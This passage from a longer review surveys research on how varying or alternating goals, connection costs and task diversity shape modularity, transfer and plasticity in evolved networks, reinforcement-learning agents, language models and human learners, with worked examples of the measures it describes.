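G₁ = (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

G₂ = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

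XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If x is true and y, w and z are false, the first XOR is true and the second is false, so the correct answer is "false" for G₁ and "true" for G₂. A circuit can still use the same two XORs for both goals. Goals that change but keep the same sub-problems are called *modularly varying goals*.

Evolution typically produced a compact circuit with no clear parts when the goal was always G₁. When the goal switched between G₁ and G₂ every 20 generations, it typically produced a circuit with three modules, one for each XOR and one that combined their outputs. The modular circuits were slightly larger, with 11 gates in one example compared with 10 for a fixed goal, but they adapted quickly after each switch because only a few connections had to change.

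Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, then measured how many generations a random population needed to first reach a goal. Populations got there much faster when the goal switched among related ones than when it stayed fixed, and the speed-up was greater for harder goals. For logic circuits, it grew roughly as T^0.7, where T is the time needed under a fixed goal. If one goal takes 100 times as long as another when fixed, its speed-up is about 25 times greater, so with switching it takes only about four times as long.

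### Measuring modularity

Most of this research measures modularity with a score called Q. It compares the share of connections that lie inside modules with the share expected if the same nodes were connected at random. For a network divided into K modules,

Q = Σ [lᵢ/L − (dᵢ/2L)²], summed over the K modules

where L is the number of connections in the network, lᵢ is the number inside module i, and dᵢ is the sum of the *degrees* of its nodes (a node's degree is its number of connections).

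Two triangles joined by one connection make a network of six nodes and seven connections. If each triangle is a module, it has three connections inside it. Two of its nodes have degree 2 and the third has degree 3, so its degrees sum to 7. Then

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 2 × (0.429 − 0.25) ≈ 0.36

If two more connections are added between the triangles, so that each node connects to one node in the other triangle, L is 9 and each triangle's degrees sum to 9. Q falls to 2 × (3/9 − 0.25), or about 0.17. If the whole network counts as a single module, Q is always 0.

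Researchers usually use a program to find the division into modules that gives the highest Q. Kashtan and Alon rescaled Q to account for the modularity of random networks, so their figures aren't comparable with the unscaled ones below.

Q is calculated only from a network's connections, so a network can score highly even if its modules don't match the parts of its task. Showing that they match requires testing what each module does.

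### Why alternating goals can separate the parts

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, explain the effect with a network small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs and two outputs, each a weighted sum of the inputs. The first goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1). The second is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). Fitness depends mainly on getting the outputs right, with a small penalty of ε times the sum of the squared weights, which has the same form as weight decay.

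Let a and b be the weights from the two inputs to the first output. The first goal requires a + b = 1, which many pairs of weights satisfy. The pair (1, 0) uses only the first input, while (0.5, 0.5) mixes the two. The mixed pair evolves when the first goal is the only one, because it has a smaller penalty: its squared weights sum to 0.5 rather than 1.

The second goal requires a − b = 1. The mixture fails because it gives a − b = 0. Only (1, 0) satisfies both goals.

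In the model, evolution moves the weights in the direction that improves fitness fastest, which takes them to the nearest pair that satisfies the current goal. Weights that start at (0, 0) move to (0.5, 0.5) under the first goal. After the switch, they move to (1, 0), and they stay close to that point through later switches. The second output's weights reach (0, 1) in the same way. Each output then depends on just one input, although neither goal alone required this.

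The modules last only while the goals keep changing. If the first goal becomes permanent, the weights slowly return to the more efficient mixture. Varma and colleagues' networks similarly lost the rule for addition when training continued without most of the sums.

The model also offers an explanation for the greater speed. With ε = 0.01, the weights approach the line a + b = 1 about 200 times as fast as they move along it towards the mixture with the smallest penalty on the weights. Switching goals removes this slow stage, because moving along one goal's line quickly improves fitness on the other goal. This explanation is less convincing for the logic circuits. In the model, a network with a fixed goal gives the right outputs as soon as it reaches the line, and spends the rest of the time reducing the penalty. In the circuit experiments, the researchers timed how long it took to get the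 outputs right at all. Kashtan and colleagues compare the slow stage to plateaus in more complex systems, where most mutations don't affect fitness, but they don't derive this connection from the model.

Randomly chosen goals don't have the same effect. With three inputs, each output has three weights. If a goal specifies the outputs for two sets of inputs, the weights that satisfy it form a line in three-dimensional space. Two random lines almost never meet, so switching between the goals keeps the weights moving around the place where the lines come closest, which is usually a poor solution to both goals. Kashtan and colleagues call this "confusion". Goals with the same parts are unusual because their lines meet, or nearly meet, at a modular solution.

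Sometimes two goals without shared modules happen to share a solution. Networks then evolve that solution quickly, but it isn't modular. So in this model, any shared solution speeds up evolution, but modules evolve only if the shared solution is modular.

If the goal switches too rarely, the network settles into the solution it would have found under a fixed goal. Switching too often doesn't give the network time to adjust when the modules have to differ slightly from one goal to the next.

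*Facilitated Variation* (2008) reports that the benefit extends to goals that have never occurred before, provided they belong to the same "language" as the old ones, meaning that they combine familiar parts in new ways. Networks that evolved under modularly varying goals had places in their genomes where a small mutation changed one module a lot and the others very little, so a mutation was more likely to produce something useful for a related goal. The agents in XLand also transferred only to new combinations of familiar parts.

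### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, doubt that changing goals explain most of the modularity in nature. They cite one finding that supports the idea, that bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks. But nobody knows how many natural environments change in this modular way, or whether they change fast enough. Modular organisms may adapt better in the long run, but natural selection can't favour a trait for its future benefits.

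A rival explanation is that selection for less wiring could produce modules as a side effect, even under a goal that never changes. A nerve fibre takes material to build and energy to run, and a longer fibre takes more of both.

They tested this with the retina task, which Kashtan and Alon had also used. A small network received eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and certain patterns on each side counted as objects. The fixed goal was to determine whether both sides contained an object. In half the experiments, only correct answers affected which networks reproduced. In the other half, the total squared length of the connections also mattered, but in only 25% of selection decisions, so that performance remained more important. Each version ran 50 times for 25,000 generations.

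| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The connection cost produced modules without any change of goal. In 39% of runs with the cost, the network also had one node that solved the left half of the problem perfectly and another that solved the right half. None of the networks selected only for performance had such a pair, so the two groups differed in what their nodes computed as well as in how they were connected.

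The last two rows come from separate tests in which Clune and colleagues took networks that already answered perfectly and changed the goal once. The networks with modules adapted far faster. However, the penalty on connections stayed in force after the change, so it may have sped up adaptation directly as well as through the modules.

A separate search found perfect networks at every level of modularity, which explains why selecting for performance alone didn't produce modules. Among the perfect networks, though, those with the least wiring were highly modular.

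Clune and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not produce modules, and adding a second, meaningless objective did not either. Counting connections instead of measuring their length still produced modules, so the effect doesn't depend on the left and right pixels being far apart.

The connection cost also raised modularity, though by less, when networks had to detect whether any four pixels were on, a task that can't be split into parts. The cost can therefore produce modules that don't correspond to anything in the task.

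The two explanations are compatible. Clune and colleagues found higher modularity (Q) when they combined a connection cost with switching goals than when they used the cost alone. Switching goals without the cost produced at most as much modularity as the cost alone, and less when the goal changed slowly. Connection costs may produce the first modules, and changing goals may then give modular organisms an advantage.

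The penalty on weights in the 2009 model favoured mixing, whereas the penalty on connections here favoured modules. Squaring the weights makes the penalty smaller when the work is spread over many weak connections. The mixture in the 2009 model uses four connections and the modular solution needs only two, so a penalty per connection would rule out the mixture even under the first goal. But it would not select the modular solution, because when both inputs are 1, each output could copy either of them. A penalty on connections can make a network sparse, but the inputs or goals must vary enough to determine which connections to keep.

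### Evolution as a learner that can overfit

*How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2015) treats the goals a population has met as training data and related goals it hasn't met as a test set. In its simulations, embryos develop into adults through a network of genes that raise or lower each other's activity. The adults look like insects with four features, such as front wings, and each feature has two useful states, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible body plans. Only three of these served as goals, one after another in a repeating cycle.

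The researchers then started development from random gene activity, without further selection, to see which body plans the network tended to produce. The results depended on how long each goal lasted within the 24 million generations.

| Generations before each switch | Body plans that developed |
| --- | --- |
| About 2 | One compromise, which matched none of the three goals |
| About 40,000 | All three goals and three new plans |
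| About 2 million | The first two goals |
| About 4 million | The first goal only |

With very fast switching, each feature took the state that most of the goals required. With very slow switching, the network settled so firmly into early goals that it could not learn the later ones. With moderate switching, it remembered all three goals and produced some new combinations, but it still favoured the old goals. No rate of switching produced all 16 plans.

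The networks were overfitting to the three past goals. As evolution went on, they matched those goals increasingly well, but their match to the whole set of 16 improved at first and then got worse, much as the urn networks of Wurgaft and colleagues moved from a general rule to a memorised table.

Kouvaris and colleagues tried three standard remedies from machine learning. Adding noise to the goals made new plans more common but only delayed the overfitting. A penalty on strong connections gave similar results but prevented the later decline. A penalty that removed connections altogether worked much better, and the network produced all 16 plans.

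With only three goals, some features will occur together by chance. Suppose two of the three insects have both front wings and back wings. A connection between the genes for the two pairs of wings helps reproduce those goals, but makes it harder to produce an insect with only one pair. Removing such connections while keeping those within each feature lets the features vary independently. The penalty has to be moderate. Above a certain strength, the network learned nothing.

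This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that changing goals may not be enough to produce general solutions, even when the goals share parts. However, the task suited the penalty on connections unusually well, because the features in the 16 plans were completely independent. If real wings and legs have to fit together, the penalty might remove connections that an animal needs.

### Why modules may stay rare

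In nature, a modular structure usually spreads to a whole species, but in some simulations it appears in only a few members of the population. Qin, Gedeon and McKay studied this difference in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?* (2018), using a task that Espinosa-Soto and Wagner introduced in 2010. A network of ten genes evolves for 500 generations to return to a particular pattern of activity after random disturbances. It then has to return to a second pattern as well, in which five genes have the same states as in the first and the other five have the opposite states. The goals accumulate instead of alternating, but they still share parts.

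Qin and colleagues first used a standard selection method that always kept the ten best networks and chose parents through contests among three networks. Modularity fell after the second pattern was introduced. It rose only when they used a gentler method, in which a network's chance of reproducing was proportional to its fitness and the best networks had no guaranteed place in the next generation. Modules were also far rarer when the networks faced the same set of disturbances in every generation.

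Modules were rare even though they could improve fitness. When Qin and colleagues took some non-modular networks with high fitness and deleted every connection between the two groups of genes by hand, fitness often rose. Better, modular versions therefore existed, but evolution hadn't found them, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Deleting one connection at a time may lower fitness until the last one is gone, but they did not establish this.

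Q also depended on how offspring inherited their connections. It averaged 0.20 when each network had a single parent, 0.29 when offspring took some genes' connections from each of two parents, and 0.34 when the split between parents followed the boundary between the two groups. That last method requires the experimenters to know where the boundary should be.

Mutations in this task also favour sparse networks, which adds to the pressure towards modules from the changing goals. The chance that a mutation removes one of a gene's incoming connections, instead of adding one, is 4r/(4r + 10 − r), where r is the number of incoming connections the gene has. The chance is 50% with two connections and 80% with five.

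### Attempts to repeat the effect

In 2022, an independent group tried to reproduce the retina result and failed. Their evolved networks were non-modular whether the goal was fixed or kept switching, and changing the mutation rate, population size or selection method made no difference. However, they had simplified the original selection method, which Qin's results suggest could matter, and they did not repeat the experiment with logic circuits. Clune and colleagues did find that switching goals produced modules in the retina task. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist, but better evidence that it depends on details of the experimental setup.

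The group's explanation is that a population alternating between the same two goals hundreds of times may evolve a tangled network that happens to need very little rewiring for that switch. This would again be a stored answer rather than a general one. The network would do badly on a third goal, but no third goal ever comes up. If this explanation is right, goals drawn from a large set with the same parts should favour modules more than a repeating pair does.

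A small follow-up tried something similar with *gradient descent*, the ordinary way to train a network, instead of simulated evolution. The network received two handwritten digits side by side. In one version, it always had to output their sum, x + y. In the other, it had to output ax + by, where a and b were whole numbers between −8 and 8 that changed every ten passes through the data. Both were set to 1 for the last ten passes. A modular network would recognise each digit separately and combine the two at the end.

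To test for this, the experimenter replaced one digit and measured how much the network's activity changed. If each digit had its own module, much of the activity would stay the same. The average change, relative to the size of the activity, was 0.68 after training on the fixed sum and 0.55 after training on changing sums. The smaller change after training on changing sums is in the expected direction, but there were only about four runs of each kind, training with changing sums sometimes failed completely, and the experimenter wasn't satisfied with the measure. If a network had learned less about the digits, its activity might also change less when one was replaced.

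There is somewhat better evidence that connection costs work with gradient descent. IAIFI, an institute for research on physics and AI, describes an experiment in which recurrent networks learned several cognitive tasks. Penalizing the absolute size of the weights was enough to produce groups of units with related functions, but each group was scattered across the network. To bring the members of each group together, the researchers placed 400 units on a 20 × 20 grid and penalized longer connections more heavily. Driscoll and colleagues' networks also shared parts between tasks, so the penalty may have made such groups easier to see as well as helping them form.

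### Images bred without a target

Goals can also change without anyone planning it. On the website Picbreeder, visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked from a small selection. The site then produced mutated versions for them to choose from next. Anyone could continue from an image that another visitor had published, so the people who contributed to an image might have had quite different goals.

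Each Picbreeder image comes from a small network that takes a point's position and outputs its colour. Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared three of these networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, with networks they trained by gradient descent to draw the same images. The two kinds of network produced almost identical pictures. The researchers could also see how each network built its picture, because plotting any unit's activity at every point produces an image.

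In the Picbreeder skull, these inner images were mostly orderly and showed features such as left-right symmetry. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while the rest still looked like a skull. In the trained network, the inner images were irregular patchworks, and changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that didn't match any part of a face.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation "fractured" and "entangled". It is *fractured* if the network encodes one piece of knowledge several times in disconnected places. For example, a network might draw the left and right halves of a skull separately, with nothing to make them match. It is *entangled* if features that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the mouth also changes the eyes. Both would make transfer harder. To draw a skull with larger eyes, a network with a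 fractured representation would have to learn the change once for each eye.

The contrast is a vivid example of how different two networks with the same output can be, but it is weak evidence about changing goals. It covers only three images from a site with thousands, and people had found those three worth developing. Judging one set of inner images to be more orderly than another is also partly a matter of taste.

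More seriously, the two kinds of network differ in much more than whether they had a target. Picbreeder networks start small and gain units and connections through mutation, while the trained networks had all their connections from the start. Visitors also saw each image's mutated offspring before choosing again. A skull whose offspring still looked like skulls would have been easier to develop further, so visitors may have selected for orderly networks without knowing it. A fairer test would be to evolve many networks that all start small and undergo the same kinds of mutation, some towards a fixed image and others by open-ended choice.

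Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large AI models may also have fractured representations, which could limit their ability to generalise and to keep learning. A network that draws one picture gives little idea of how likely this is, because it has only one fixed task, whereas a language model trains on text that uses the same knowledge in many different ways.

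## Long sequences of new tasks: the Banyan experiments

DeepMind tested its XLand agents with frozen weights, so the tests didn't measure how well the agents would cope with further training. An agent that never stops training meets one set of tasks after another, and it has to learn each new set with weights shaped by the earlier ones. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a game called Banyan to find out how task diversity affects this kind of learning.

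### How Banyan builds its tasks

A Banyan agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid and turns the objects there into a goal object. In an invented example, the goal is a green star. The agent has to change a red circle into a blue square and then put the square next to a yellow triangle, which merges the two into the star. The agent can see the whole grid and knows the goal, but it can't see the recipe.

Three parts of a task can vary independently:

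- The *layout* is the arrangement of walls.
- The *object assignment* determines which objects the recipe uses. A recipe of the same form might change a white ring into a black cross and merge the cross with a pink square.
- The *topology* is the form of the recipe: how many steps it has, how they depend on one another, and which of them merge objects or change a single one. A recipe that merges two objects first and then changes the result has a different topology.

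The combination rules stay the same, so a given pair of objects that merges always makes the same product. If the agent merges two objects the recipe doesn't call for, it loses a point and the episode ends. Recipes have up to six levels, and the short ones are parts of the long ones, so the agent can progress from short recipes to long ones.

Seth and colleagues trained agents on one pool of tasks and then switched them to another. They measure forward transfer by the *transfer gap*:

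transfer gap = success at the start of the new pool − success at the end of the old pool

If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks at the end of one pool and 50% at the start of the next, the gap is −0.30. Backward transfer is the change in success on the old pool from the end of training on it to some later time. If the agent later succeeds on only 65% of the old tasks, backward transfer is −0.15, which indicates forgetting.

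An agent that succeeds on just 10% of the old tasks and 10% of the new ones has a gap of zero, so the gap is informative only alongside the success rates.

### A single change of tasks

In the simplest experiment, agents switched pools once. The first pool varied in only one respect, with 1 to 10,000 layouts, 1 to 10,000 object assignments or 1 to 256 topologies. The second pool always contained 10,000 new layouts, 10,000 new object assignments or 256 new topologies. Agents trained for 100 million steps on each pool, whatever its size.

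More diversity of any kind brought the transfer gap closer to zero and made the agents succeed more often at the start of the new pool. This happened with both proximal policy optimisation, the method used in CoinRun, and a method that learns to predict how much reward each action will bring. With the second method, diversity also made the agent's predictions more accurate on the first data from the new pool.

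Agents also seemed to learn more from extra topologies than from extra layouts or object assignments. Seth and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that has learned one topology can follow the same order of steps when the walls or objects change, but has to learn a new order for each new topology.

Topologies stood out in backward transfer too, as the only kind of diversity that improved it. Seth and colleagues don't say why, though the same explanation might apply.

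Other kinds of diversity may improve backward transfer in other games. In PointMass, a simpler game in which the agent steers a point around a flat arena, the researchers varied only the object assignments. Increasing the number of assignments from 1 to 1,000 raised the transfer gap from about −0.95 to −0.5 and backward transfer from about −0.8 to zero.

### Ten pools in a row

In the main experiment, agents trained on ten pools, one after another. Each pool had n full-length recipes and n layouts, giving 256 combinations for n = 16 and 65,536 for n = 256. Individual objects could return in later pools, but layouts, full-length topologies, mergers and transformations could not. Knowing that a blue square and a yellow triangle make a green star was therefore useless in the next pool. Only more general knowledge could carry over, such as how to get around walls or in what order to do things.

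| Recipes and layouts per pool (n) | Success at the end of the tenth pool |
| --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 0.81 |

With n = 16, success at the end of each pool rose from about 0.69 on the first pool to 0.94 on the tenth. With n = 256, it was about 0.77 on the first pool, 0.79 on the third and 0.81 on the tenth. The more diverse training (n = 256) was 8 percentage points ahead after the first pool but 13 behind after the tenth.

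Agents with n = 256 began each new pool of tasks at about the level they had reached on the previous one, but another 100 million steps of practice hardly raised that level. With n = 16, performance dropped more at each switch, but practice more than made up for the drop. A test with frozen weights measures only the starting level, so it can't detect this kind of plateau.

The agents with n = 256 were still learning, though. Their success on the first pool rose from 0.77 to 0.93 as they trained on the next nine pools, without further practice on it. Seth and colleagues conclude that training kept improving what the agents knew about all the pools at the expense of what was specific to the current one.

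The agents may simply have scored low because they had too little training time. Each pool lasted 100 million steps, which gave them about 6 million steps per full-length recipe with n = 16 but only 390,000 with n = 256. Meng and colleagues' networks faced the same trade-off between the number of mathematical tasks and the amount of training on each. Training longer on each pool would show how much of the plateau is due to limited training time.

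Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, however. At the end of the sequence, the agents succeeded on 93% of tasks in the first pool and 81% in the tenth, even though they had last practised the first pool 900 million steps earlier. The two pools had the same number of recipes and had received the same amount of training, so a pool's position in the sequence seems to matter.

### Attempts to remove the plateau

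Seth and colleagues tried five changes to the agent, none of which restored steady improvement with n = 256:

- **Larger networks.** They tested 16 combinations of sizes for the agent's memory and its output layers. At every size, the most diverse pools led to the least learning over the sequence.
- **Replay.** After each new pool, the agent spent an extra 20 million steps on an earlier one.
- **Continual backpropagation.** This method keeps replacing a few of the network's least-used units with fresh ones.
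- **Separate output heads.** Each pool had its own final layer for choosing actions, while the rest of the network was shared. Success fell to about 0.1 at every switch before recovering to the level of the other methods, and the improvement on the first pool disappeared.
- **A transformer.** It replaced the recurrent network that served as the agent's memory.

The researchers made these changes mostly one at a time, and they acknowledge that a combination might work.

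They also repeated the experiment in Kinetix, a game with simulated physics in which the agent controls motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green object touch a blue one without touching a red one, but a program can generate millions of different scenes. Agents kept improving from pool to pool when each pool had 256 scenes, but levelled off when each had 65,536. Backward transfer to the first pool was strongly negative with 256 scenes and positive with 65,536, so in Kinetix the agents that kept learning new tasks also forgot old ones.

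Most of the ten-pool results come from only three runs per setting, or five for the transformer, so the exact success rates are uncertain. The direction of the effect is more certain, because final success fell at every step from n = 16 to n = 256, and the plateau also appeared in a different game and with many network sizes.

Seth and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a form of *primacy bias*. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) introduced this term for agents that rely too much on their early experience and ignore useful later evidence. Periodically resetting part of the agent consistently improved its performance. In Banyan, the features an agent learned on its first few pools might similarly determine what it could learn from the rest.

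This would explain why the agents ended up better at the first pool than at the tenth. Seth and colleagues haven't tested it, but their existing results don't rule it out. Continual backpropagation replaces only the units that the network uses least, so it would leave well-used early features in place. Separate heads give each pool a new final layer, but that layer still depends on the old features. A better test would be to reset the layers that hold those features before each new pool and see whether the agents then learn more from it.

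### Loss of plasticity

Networks can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. This differs from forgetting, because a network could perform every old task as well as before and still be unable to learn another.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They randomly paired 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks. A network might have to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. For each task, it made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and was then tested on 200 new ones. Random pairs are equally hard on average, so a fall in accuracy over the series means the network is getting worse at learning.

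Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen to about that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or lower. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier preprint from the same group, reported a drop from 89% to 77%. Well-tuned networks often improved over the first few tasks before declining, so a short experiment could have shown only the benefit of earlier training.

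In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained networks to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while continuing to train them on the old ones. They compared these networks with others trained from scratch at each stage. Earlier training helped at first, but beyond 40 kinds of object it became a growing disadvantage. With all 100, accuracy was 5% lower than for a network trained from scratch.

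By this standard, the Banyan agents with n = 256 hadn't lost plasticity. They reached 0.77 on their first pool, which they started untrained, and 0.81 on their tenth. Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues designed to prevent loss of plasticity, worked on their image tasks but didn't remove the plateau in Banyan.

Loss of plasticity can occur even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. Most units in its network had become *dormant* (hardly ever active), and the weights had grown steadily.

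A penalty on large weights reduced the problem in many cases, and on ImageNet it let networks keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Continual backpropagation did better. It gives each replacement unit random incoming weights but sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. In one layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

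The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes primacy bias as an early account of the same problem. Researchers first blamed overfitting to early data but have since turned to measurable causes, such as dormant units and growing weights.

Most of these experiments switch tasks abruptly, which may make loss of plasticity look worse than it usually is. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended each task into the next, for instance by gradually increasing the share of training examples from the new task. Networks then kept much more of their ability to fit new training examples and to generalise from them, two abilities that can decline separately.

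Liu and Mou argue that after a small change, a good solution to the old task is still close to a good solution to the new one, so training can track the solution as it moves. After a large change, the old weights may be a bad place to start. Their proof assumes that each small change only slightly stretches or rotates the loss landscape, but real tasks may not change this way.

Small language models, at least, also lose plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting vocabulary embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

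For all but the smallest models, training on the other languages first made Vietnamese easier to learn and later made it harder. The decline began later in larger models. The researchers estimate that it starts after

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

turns of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. A model with a billion weights would begin to decline after about 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation to three times the size of the largest model they tested, from a fit with several outliers. The changes were also small. In the largest model, the benefit from the other languages amounted to little more than 1.5% on their measure of learning.

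The decline also occurred when three of the smaller models trained on all eight languages mixed together. A model with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens of mixed training to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at its first test, compared with 320 billion when it trained on the languages in turn. This suggests that abrupt changes speed up the decline but aren't necessary for it, though the comparison is rough because the first test came after 5 billion tokens in one case and 40 billion in the other. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also measured dormant units, the size of the weights and changes in the attention layers, but none of these consistently tracked the decline.

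### Documents in a repeating cycle

In Banyan, a pool never came back unless the researchers used replay. Theoretical work suggests that repetition protects old knowledge. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) analyses tasks that return in a fixed cycle, as when a pedestrian detector keeps training through morning, noon, evening and night. According to *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025), repeating tasks limits forgetting in linear models, whether the tasks come in a cycle or in random order. That paper also proves that random order limits forgetting even without repeats, as long as one set of weights can solve all the tasks.

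A fixed cycle can also have a stranger effect. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with a billion weights on 100 news articles in a fixed order. They made ten updates on each article before moving to the next, and repeated the whole series five times. The model never received two articles together, so it couldn't learn their order from the text.

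As expected, the model's loss on the first article rose while it trained on the others. But on the second pass, the loss peaked around the 60th article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came round again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass. The same thing happened with the other articles. Yang and colleagues call this *anticipatory recovery*, and they measure it as

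recovery = (highest loss − loss just before the article returns) / (highest loss − loss just after the article was last trained on)

Suppose the loss on an article is 0.5 just after training, rises to 2.5, and then falls to 1.5 before the article returns. The recovery is (2.5 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 0.5) = 0.5.

When the researchers shuffled the articles on each pass, the loss on an article kept rising until that article returned. With a fixed order, the model also had a lower loss on each article just before training on it, averaged over the later passes. In a separate comparison of four model sizes, a model with 410 million weights had a loss by this measure of 1.09 with a fixed order and 1.34 with shuffling. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the losses were 1.34 with a fixed order and 1.79 with shuffling. Recovery was much weaker in a model with 160 million weights, and generally grew stronger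 with size.

The "anticipatory" effect seems to have a simpler cause than the model predicting which article comes next. Training on an article helped with the one before it nearly as much as with the one after it. The model's weights also moved in a spiral that made one turn per pass, so they came back near their earlier position as an article was about to return. Yang and colleagues think the model gradually learns to represent neighbouring articles similarly, so that training on one also reduces the loss on the others.

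The articles had no systematic overlap in content, so the recovery came from their fixed order, not from a shared rule. An old task can therefore become easier without practice even if the learner has found nothing general. A repeating order can't explain the gains on the first Banyan pool, because the ten pools never formed a repeating cycle. Yang and colleagues tested the model only on the articles it had trained on, so their experiment shows how a model recovers text it had forgotten, but not whether a repeating order helps it with new text.

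## How people learn when tasks vary, alternate or recur

Psychologists studied how animals and people cope with changing tasks long before anyone trained networks on such tasks. Some of their results closely resemble those for networks, but this is weak evidence that two learners work in the same way unless both did the same task. Only some researchers have compared them on the same task.

### Monkeys that learned to learn

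In 1949, the American psychologist Harry Harlow described an experiment in which monkeys worked through 344 problems. In each problem, a monkey chose repeatedly between two objects, only one of which ever had food under it. Each new problem used two new objects. According to Medin (1972), this was the first experiment designed specifically to study how monkeys transfer what they learn from one problem to another.

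On the first trial of a problem, a monkey can only guess which object is right, but it can use the outcome on later trials. Researchers therefore judge its skill by how accuracy changes from the second trial on. In Harlow's first problems, accuracy rose gradually over many trials. By the last problems, the monkeys chose correctly almost every time from the second trial. Harlow called what they had acquired a *learning set*.

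Preferring particular objects would not have helped the monkeys, because the objects kept changing. They needed a method, such as choosing the same object again if it had food under it and otherwise switching. The invented agent with two buttons learned the same strategy.

This is only a resemblance. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer needed about 6,000 tasks before it began to learn new ones from examples, but comparing that number with the monkeys' 344 is not very informative, because sorting scrambled images is much harder than telling two objects apart, and the monkeys had been distinguishing objects all their lives.

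### Varied practice

"Varied practice" can mean changing the number of examples, their variety, their order or their spacing. A tennis coach can have a player aim serves at two targets or at twenty, and can place the targets close together or far apart. The player can finish practising one target before starting the next or mix them, and can fit the practice into one afternoon or spread it over a month.

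Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, argue that researchers in different fields keep rediscovering, under new names, the principle that more variable practice usually makes learning harder at first but leads to more general and robust performance later. In *The role of variability* (2022), the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics says the review draws on over 150 studies, on topics from language and movement to recognising faces.

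Something similar happens in networks when researchers rotate, recolour or partly cover their training pictures. A figure by Raviv, published by Newswise, uses pictures of a fox to illustrate how these changes slow early learning but improve later recognition. This comparison also rests on a resemblance between general findings about people and general findings about networks.

Varied practice can also help without giving the learner a general rule. Suppose one person practises throwing a ball from 2 and 6 metres, and another practises only from 4 metres. In a test at 6.5 metres, the first person has practised at a distance only half a metre shorter, while the second person's practice distance was 2.5 metres shorter. The first may therefore do better just by remembering similar throws. Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice*, point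 out that many studies ignore such differences in similarity. They used a projectile-launching game to develop an account that explains the benefits through stored instances instead of a general understanding of the task.

### Mixing examples or taking them in turn

Much of the large literature on practice order is about learning categories from examples. In a 2008 experiment by Kornell and Bjork, people saw six landscapes by each of 12 painters, for three seconds each. The paintings of six artists came in blocks, one artist at a time, and those of the other six were interleaved. People then had to say who had painted landscapes they hadn't seen before. They were more accurate for the artists whose work had been interleaved.

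Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity matters*, combined 59 studies of this kind. They measured the benefit of interleaving by *Hedges' g*, the difference between the average scores under the two orders, divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. The last column below converts each value into the share of blocked learners that an average interleaved learner would outscore, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

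| Material | Benefit of interleaving (g) | Blocked learners outscored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All studies | 0.42 | 66% |
| Paintings | 0.67 | 75% |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 | 63% |
| Words | −0.39 | 35% |

For explanatory texts and for tastes, the results were mixed and the average effect wasn't statistically significant. For words, blocking was better.

Interleaving helped more when the categories resembled each other, when the examples within a category differed, and when the material was complex. Brunmair and Richter think this pattern best fits a theory about attention. When learners see paintings by two similar artists one after the other, they notice how the artists differ. A run of examples from one category instead draws attention to what they share, which can be what a learner needs for words. Someone who reads *bateau*, *cadeau* and *gâteau* in a row can easily notice that the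 same ending always makes the same sound, and one of the studies in which blocking worked better taught French pronunciation rules.

What the teacher mixes also matters. In one study of fractions, fifth and sixth graders did better when the problem types were interleaved than when the diagram types were. Similarly, varying everything in CoinRun except the coin's position did not help the agents learn to seek the coin.

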